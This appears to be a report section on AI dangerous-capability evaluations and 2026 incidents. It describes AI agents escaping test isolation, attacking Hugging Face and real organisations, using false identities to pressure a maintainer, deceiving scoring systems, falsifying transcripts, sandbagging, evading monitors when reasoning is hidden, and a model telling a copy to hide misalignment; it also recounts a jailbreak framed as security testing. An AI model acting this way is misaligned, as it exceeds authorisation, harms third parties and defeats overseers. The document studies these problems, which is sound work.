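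OpenAI had evidence of what such agents could do. Between them, its models had solved 700 of the 898 exercises, though none had solved the other 198. Agents in training had also already got around the isolation. In May they used the software service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and in June they gained administrator control of the service. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the security response in July did not know how significant it was. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI blocked a known route to administrator control, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. Within about a day, agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

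In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. These agents used login details they found exposed online and previously unreported software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data.

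The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises are impossible by the permitted method. The agents had worked out the answers another way, but they assumed that the scoring system would reject answers obtained like that. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring system in fact checked only the answer, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

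The agents also achieved more together than separate tests would have suggested, a possibility that Spera's proof allows for. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with a very long run. The group did so partly because some agents gave up their own exercises to run experiments for the rest. OpenAI had meant to measure agents working alone, so even an accurate score would have applied to a different system from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

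### An internet connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the earliest in April, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three models and three organisations.

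The exercises ran in an environment provided by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude therefore did not have to escape the environment to reach the internet. It got in by basic means, such as weak passwords, which required much less skill than the attacks in AISI's simulations.

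The three models behaved differently when they came across signs that the targets were real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from its live systems. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
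- *Claude Mythos 5* published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further. Early on, its reasoning had stated that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- *An unreleased research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

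All three models were skilled enough to break in, so their behaviour differed because of their dispositions and what they believed about their situation. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents under different conditions cannot establish a trend.

### An internet connection left open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises. AISI had chosen to give the models open internet access and switch off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out what a capable attacker might get from the models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the task.

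In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI staff discovered the activity on 28 July, when an alarm flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs within about an hour.

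No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. An error in some prompts also made the exercise seem impossible to complete within its intended scope. This error does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

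Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). These percentages are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used, and a single agent carried out most of the actions in one sustained effort.

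### A campaign in which people supplied the purpose

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an attack by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by presenting the work as legitimate security testing, so the attack did not require Claude to have a harmful aim.

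Claude's errors limited the campaign. It sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the errors did not stop the campaign, because the attackers could compensate for them. An estimate of the possible harm based on how reliably Claude worked alone would have been too low.

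By July 2026, agents could do some of this checking without people. When one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack found a way to extract data, another reproduced the result and posted it before hundreds more joined in. The newer models still made mistakes. Throughout the attack, the agents misunderstood how the scoring system worked.

### From tests to real systems

Ability measured in tests carried over to real systems. AISI had concluded in April that a leading model could attack weakly defended networks if someone gave it access, and Anthropic's six runs fit that description. The attack on Hugging Face went beyond what AISI had shown, because the agents obtained their own access and took over parts of a technology company's working systems. But hundreds of agents took part, so the attack does not show what one agent could do against a strong defence.

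The obstacles missing from AISI's simulation mattered in some cases but not in others. An attentive maintainer defeated Mythos 5's attempt to plant code, and Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. But neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. Anyone making an inability argument that relies on competent defenders therefore has to specify which defenders they mean.

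In each of the three incidents of 2026, an assumption about access was wrong. OpenAI assumed its software service would not give agents a way out, Anthropic assumed there was no connection, and AISI assumed an open connection was safe enough. OpenAI's case is the strongest evidence for including reachable capabilities in a bound, because its agents turned limited access into much wider access. Anthropic's case can be explained without such skill, and checking the connection before testing could have revealed the problem. Limits on affordances and permissions can make up for uncertainty about a model's ability only if somebody verifies that they are in place.

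None of the incidents required a lasting hostile aim. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, says the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The agents pursued a narrow task, sometimes deceptively and sometimes after acknowledging in their reasoning that the action was wrong or out of scope. A safety argument limited to malicious users and models with long-term plans would have missed these cases. An argument that the models were unable to cause the harm would have covered them, since it doesn't depend on motive, but by 2026 these models were able to cause it.

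Several agents that read the message board at OpenAI declined to take part because they recognised the activity as unethical, but this did not prevent the attack either. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's main phase joined in. When a developer runs thousands of copies of a model, even a small share that misbehaves may cause harm.

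### What a list of incidents leaves out

We hear only about attacks that somebody notices and discloses. Anthropic discovered its April incident in July, and only because another company's incident had led it to look. A criminal or a government has much stronger reasons than a developer to keep an attack secret. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer has no record to search.

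Even a complete list of successful attacks would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many times models had the chance to attack. Anthropic's review comes closest to giving one, with six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which Claude *could have* obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not report in how many of them the connection was open and a real target turned up. Among those runs, the rate may have been far higher. The incidents also come from tests with safeguards reduced or switched off, often with exercises that the agents could not solve as intended, so they are a poor guide to how often models would attack real systems in ordinary use.

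A successful attack shows only a lower limit on the attacker's ability. Early on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down, so nobody knows how much further they would have got. OpenAI also set the period for the outside investigation and agreed with the investigators on its seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

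The records also have weaknesses. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scoring system. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect. The researchers also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the material, and they caught it making several errors.

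The absence of an incident is harder to interpret than an incident. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an argument against alarm about the Mythos models. The argument is that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is some evidence against the most extreme predictions. But we would also have seen no catastrophe if the model could cause one but refused, if filters blocked the requests, if no competent attacker tried, or if an attack went undetected.

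How much a period without a catastrophe should reassure us depends on how likely the ability was to appear if the model had it, as with a failed attempt to recover a hidden ability. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has the ability, and that a capable model would have had a 10 per cent chance of causing a visible catastrophe in that period. If no catastrophe occurs, the chance that the model has the ability falls only to about 47 per cent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a capable model would be to cause a catastrophe, and the likelihood is probably low for a new model whose developer filters requests and watches for misuse.

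### One rate with two causes

Evaluators know how many times they ran a simulation, so they can calculate how often a model attacks, which they can't do from incident reports alone. In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulation in which a model could attack targets outside its task, though nobody had asked it to. The developer's hacking filters were off. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

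It is tempting to conclude that Astra is 4.6 times as dangerous, or 4.6 times as badly behaved. But a model completes an unrequested attack only if it tries and then succeeds:

> P(completes an attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

The first factor is disposition and the second is ability under the conditions of the test. These invented figures show how very different combinations of the two factors produce almost the same two results.

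| Possible explanation | Sol tries | Sol succeeds when it tries | Astra tries | Astra succeeds when it tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra is more capable and equally inclined to attack | 40% | 16% | 40% | 73% |
| Astra is equally capable and more inclined to attack | 8% | 80% | 37% | 80% |
| Astra is more capable and less inclined to attack | 63% | 10% | 32% | 90% |

Each rate still sets a minimum for both factors, because neither can be smaller than their product. Astra must have tried in at least 29.2 per cent of runs and succeeded in at least 29.2 per cent of its attempts. A high rate is therefore evidence of both ability and disposition, while a low rate shows only that at least one of them is low. For Sol, at least one factor must be 25 per cent or less (the square root of 6.3 per cent), but the rate does not show which, so a developer could not use it to argue that Sol lacked the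 ability.

OpenAI's test ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket is a software security company with an interest in the subject, but the figures are OpenAI's. Both results can be correct, because the tests differed and going beyond a target may take much less skill than completing an attack on it. They would fit the last row of the table, in which the newer model attacks less often but usually succeeds. Astra's score of zero on OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's simulation.

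A model's instructions and harness can change how often it behaves harmfully, even if the model itself stays the same. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. That would reduce a rate of 29.2 per cent to less than 0.3 per cent. However, anyone who stole the model's parameters and ran them in another harness could bring the behaviour back.

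Evaluators could separate a model's ability from its disposition to attack by counting only genuine attempts, as the conditional analysis of ability does. If the model rarely tries, they can run a second test in which they instruct it to attack and count the successes. In The Last Ones, for example, AISI told Mythos Preview to take over the network, so its 3 successes in 10 attempts are much stronger evidence of its ability than of what it would do unasked.

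## What developers have claimed, and what they have withdrawn

Most of what the public learns about a new model's dangerous abilities comes from the company that built it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model, describing their tests and conclusions. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. A developer usually makes an inability argument by reporting that a model is below one of these thresholds.

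OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each kind of harm, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is High in hacking if, for instance, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold called CB-1 for significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Another threshold is for AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers or greatly speed up their work.

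### When a developer can no longer rule an ability out

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI still placed its models just below High in biology. That July it treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code, as High as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, that model became the first that OpenAI treated as High in hacking, again as a precaution. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in hacking. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model to be Critical in hacking.

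In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make known weapons. It has classified its strongest models on the same precautionary basis ever since. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1. It treats each new model as passing CB-1 because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that it classified conservatively.

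Such caution is reasonable when missing a danger would be far worse than applying needless safeguards. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the model has the ability. A precautionary classification is therefore weak evidence that a model has the ability. It also gives the developer less reason to find out, because more testing would change its decision only if the testing could show that the model lacks the ability.

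Once a developer classifies a model this way, it can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause that harm, whether or not the model really could. The safety of the release then depends on refusal training, filters and access restrictions. Lawrence Chan of METR described this change in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, saying that developers would stop claiming that the AI cannot do dangerous things and start claiming that it cannot do them while people are watching it very closely.

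### A forecast from early 2025

In the same article Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". For known biological weapons, this came true months before the year was up, at least for the two companies' strongest models. For hacking, OpenAI's February 2026 classification came about a year after his prediction.

The prediction was wrong about novel weapons and AI research. In September 2026, about twenty months after the prediction, Anthropic was still arguing that its best model was not capable enough to cross either threshold. The prediction was also at least premature about harm from a model's own aims, since in June 2026 METR still regarded capability as the main limit on catastrophic loss of control.

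An argument that a model is incapable of serious harm can fail because the model has become dangerous or because the evidence for its safety has become too weak. In biology, the evidence became too weak first. The companies stopped claiming inability for the models of mid-2025, though novices in Active Site's laboratory trial got little measurable help from models of that generation. Hacking is different, because agents had broken into real organisations by the summer of 2026.

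### Whether the reports supported their conclusions

Outsiders had objected to the companies' reasoning before most of these changes. In the LessWrong essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test scores without explaining why those scores implied safety. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and nearly reached the maximum on the fourth. It still concluded that the model was below High, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

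The reports on hacking also did not say what score would be dangerous. OpenAI said its models did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, but one of its systems, Deep Research, solved 70 per cent of them. Without a stated threshold, a reader cannot tell whether that score is safe.

Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for an earlier version of Claude, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in the company's own tests, a gain one-tenth the size of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for the earlier model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these examples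 because too little is public for a systematic check, so they don't show how often such large errors occurred.

In partial defence, one reader of the essay argued that high thresholds are reasonable because tests leave out much of what real work requires, such as keeping track of a long project and learning from it. A model could then score like an expert and still be little use to an attacker, so it would not matter much if testers failed to draw out some of its ability. The same reader could not see why Anthropic considered Opus 4 possibly dangerous but the slightly weaker Sonnet 4 safe. Another commenter claimed to have found previously unknown software flaws with Sonnet 4, and blamed the low hacking scores on the testers' lack of skill.

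The laboratory trial, which used several of the models in question, later gave this defence some support. The companies may have been right about biology in early 2025. But the trial had not begun when they drew their conclusions, and the scores they published were evidence against those conclusions. Stein-Perlman's criticism of their reasoning holds even if they were right.

### The argument that Claude cannot replace Anthropic's researchers

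By September 2026 Anthropic had answered part of the objection. Its argument that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold for AI research includes a test with a stated passing score. Anthropic built the test from engineering problems its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 per cent.

The margin is narrower than it may look. To reach 85 per cent, the model's odds of success would have to rise about 4.5-fold, roughly a tenth of the increase the new scaffold produced in Barnett and Thiergart's example. Such a jump is less likely here, since Anthropic has a strong incentive to run its own model well on its own engineering problems. But Clymer and colleagues had in mind a system that could barely manage the simplest version of a task, and Opus 5.5 solves more than half of these problems. The 85 per cent level is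 also Anthropic's own judgement, and a model that fell short of it might still do enough of the work to change how fast the company progresses.

Anthropic therefore also looks at the pace of its research. The Opus 5.5 card reports that Anthropic's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. This evidence avoids some of the usual problems with elicitation, because the people using the model are skilled, have months to learn how to use it, and want their projects to succeed, so they work harder than any red team to get results from it.

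But the measure mostly covers work done before Opus 5.5 was finished, so it is better evidence about earlier models than about what the new one will do once everyone at the company uses it. To attribute a change in pace to AI, Anthropic also has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, while hiring and computing power were changing too. A brief doubling of the pace would not count, because the acceleration has to be sustained.

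As an outside evaluator, METR (2026) examined whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had access through Anthropic's developer API for ten business days and gave the model five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning.

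Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion. This is weaker than confirmation, because METR says it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR worked without pay and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Outside testing is still useful because the testers had no stake in the release. But in ten days they could hardly have searched for better scaffolds as thoroughly as the rest of the world will after release.

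The test score, the measured pace and the staff's experience all suggest that Opus 5.5 cannot replace Anthropic's researchers. Because they have different weaknesses, their agreement makes this conclusion fairly likely. But the model does not fall far short, and another gain as large as the one that separates recent models might be enough to close the gap.

### The argument about novel weapons

For CB-2, the argument depends mainly on expert judgement. Across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released earlier in September. Expert red-teamers found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic names three of these weaknesses: the model struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users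 without the relevant expertise did not notice.

Some of these weaknesses protect better than others. An attacker could reduce the model's reliance on abstracts by giving it complete papers and software that makes it read them. The unnoticed errors would hamper a novice, but a team trying to develop a new weapon would probably include someone who could catch many of them. Only the lack of new ideas looks hard for an attacker to fix, and it is also the hardest of the three to measure. The published summary gives no passing level for it comparable to the 85 per cent in AI research.

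For Mythos 5.1, the judgement appears to have relied on fewer than ten experts, three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The automated tests were also limited. In one, the model had to learn how RNA sequences behave and design new ones. It had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Scores on AISI's software tests kept rising beyond a million tokens, but nobody knows whether scores on RNA design would too.

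Anthropic has also changed what the finding means. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, the threshold used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts, but now describes one that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new threshold is more definite but seems harder to reach, because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without replacing any of them.

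The change in wording mattered within weeks. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. Under the earlier wording, a model that gives such actors significant help might well have crossed the threshold. Readers comparing cards from different months therefore have to check whether the threshold has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research since the previous report.

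### Clearing one model by comparison with another

Anthropic cleared its next two models largely by comparing them with Opus 5.5. It reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 must be below CB-2 and the AI research threshold because Opus 5.5 is below both and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, Anthropic ran only automated tests of weapons-related ability, without the trials involving experts and other participants.

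Stein-Perlman had objected to a similar comparison in 2025, when Anthropic stressed that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4. This did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous. The 2026 comparison is sounder because it starts from a model that Anthropic had cleared. But it relies on that clearance, so if the experts were wrong about Opus 5.5, Anthropic may be wrong about all three models.

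The comparison works only if the weaker model is weaker at whatever the harm requires, which a general score does not guarantee. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests, Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93 and Opus 5.5 169.12. Yet Anthropic estimates that Sonnet is well below Opus in developing novel weapons, so the index evidently misses something important about that ability. Haiku 5.5, though weaker overall, did better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting some properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new ones.

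Price and speed can matter as well. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it described the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, found the comparison sensible, provided somebody had confirmed that Opus 5's half price and somewhat higher speed did not change the conclusion. An attacker with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts with the cheaper model, which may matter more than a small difference in skill.

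### Tests that models outgrow

Developers rely on comparisons and expert opinion partly because models now score too well on many of the tests that once ruled out dangerous abilities. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, published LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on its task of finding errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts who could use the internet. Models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023, according to Transformer.

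Once a model passes such a test, the test can no longer show that the model is safe, although the model is not necessarily dangerous. Developers do not always acknowledge this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that it no longer considered its version of LAB-Bench a valid way to rule out a dangerous ability. A few months later, it reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same test. According to Stein-Perlman, it did not mention its earlier statement.

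In a February 2026 test of AI research ability, Claude Opus 4.6 used an experimental scaffold to achieve a 427-fold speedup in code. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. To conclude that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on their general impressions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that the process was breaking down. By July he was complaining that models had reached the top of the scale on the autonomy tests and that Anthropic was judging by feel.

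This is partly because evaluators prefer proxy tasks that current models can already do in part, since a task that every model fails completely can't measure progress. Such tasks give the earliest warning, but they are also the first that can no longer show a safe margin. The test behind the 55.8 per cent score measures a wider range of ability, but models will presumably outgrow it too. The remaining kinds of evidence, such as expert red-teaming, trials with people, and measurements of what happens inside the company, take longer and cost more to produce.

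### What developers say about sandbagging

These arguments all assume that the model was trying. In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic supports its view of catastrophic misalignment with eight claims. The first, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harmful work without detection. Most of the others concern the models' dispositions and the safeguards that would limit the harm. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the claim about ability matters most in that case.

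Anthropic treats sandbagging as a possible harm in itself. It uses the term "diffuse sandbagging", which in AI control research means poor work spread over many tasks, none of them very harmful alone, such as a model doing safety research slightly badly for months. The same behaviour could also distort evidence about how much a model can speed up AI research, because a model that held back in its daily work would slow the measured pace of development and appear less capable.

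Anthropic lists the main ways the argument might fail. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or dispositions may change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" that month, because the hacking incidents had made it less certain.

Anthropic tests covert ability by giving a model an assigned job and a secret harmful task while an automated monitor watches. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's written reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one test. Anthropic points out that its monitors can read the reasoning in practice. The model's apparent inability to act unnoticed therefore depends on Anthropic continuing to let its monitors read the reasoning, and on the model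 continuing to write its plans there.

Haiku 5.5 succeeded only 6 per cent of the time on the same test with its reasoning hidden. Anthropic explains that the model often declined to try, so its success rate when it did try must be higher, though the monitor still caught most of those attempts.

In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies in tests, because they might have learned to evade detection. It had seen the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported cases in which a model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR believes ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether a model has learned to evade detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

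Redwood Research describes a step beyond ordinary red-teaming for a model that might behave differently once in use. The developer builds a second model as a pessimistic stand-in, to show how the first might perform if it had been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests). Red-teaming alone cannot establish this, because a red team can spend months improving prompts and tools while the model keeps holding back.

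After their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers fine-tune models on the tested tasks to remove possible sandbagging. Yet Alexa Pan noted in a July 2026 analysis for Redwood Research that developers had rarely used task-specific fine-tuning to find the upper limit of what a model could do. One exception is OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing the model's parameters. For other models, developers usually base a finding of inability on tests that use prompting, tools and versions trained to refuse less. These methods are weaker safeguards against sandbagging than task-specific fine-tuning.

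### What Europe asks of elicitation

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses this gap. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who accept its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they test models for the most serious risks. They must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The suggested techniques include fine-tuning, more computing time, and better prompts, scaffolds and tools.

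The Code also sets a minimum standard: evaluators should be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being tested, and should give the model tools and scaffolds like those it will have in use. This comes close to requiring the kind of training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss if the model is open-weight, but a developer could meet the minimum without any fine-tuning if customers reach the model only through its service. The duty to minimise deception would still give that developer a reason to fine-tune, but the Code lets developers and regulators decide how much is enough.
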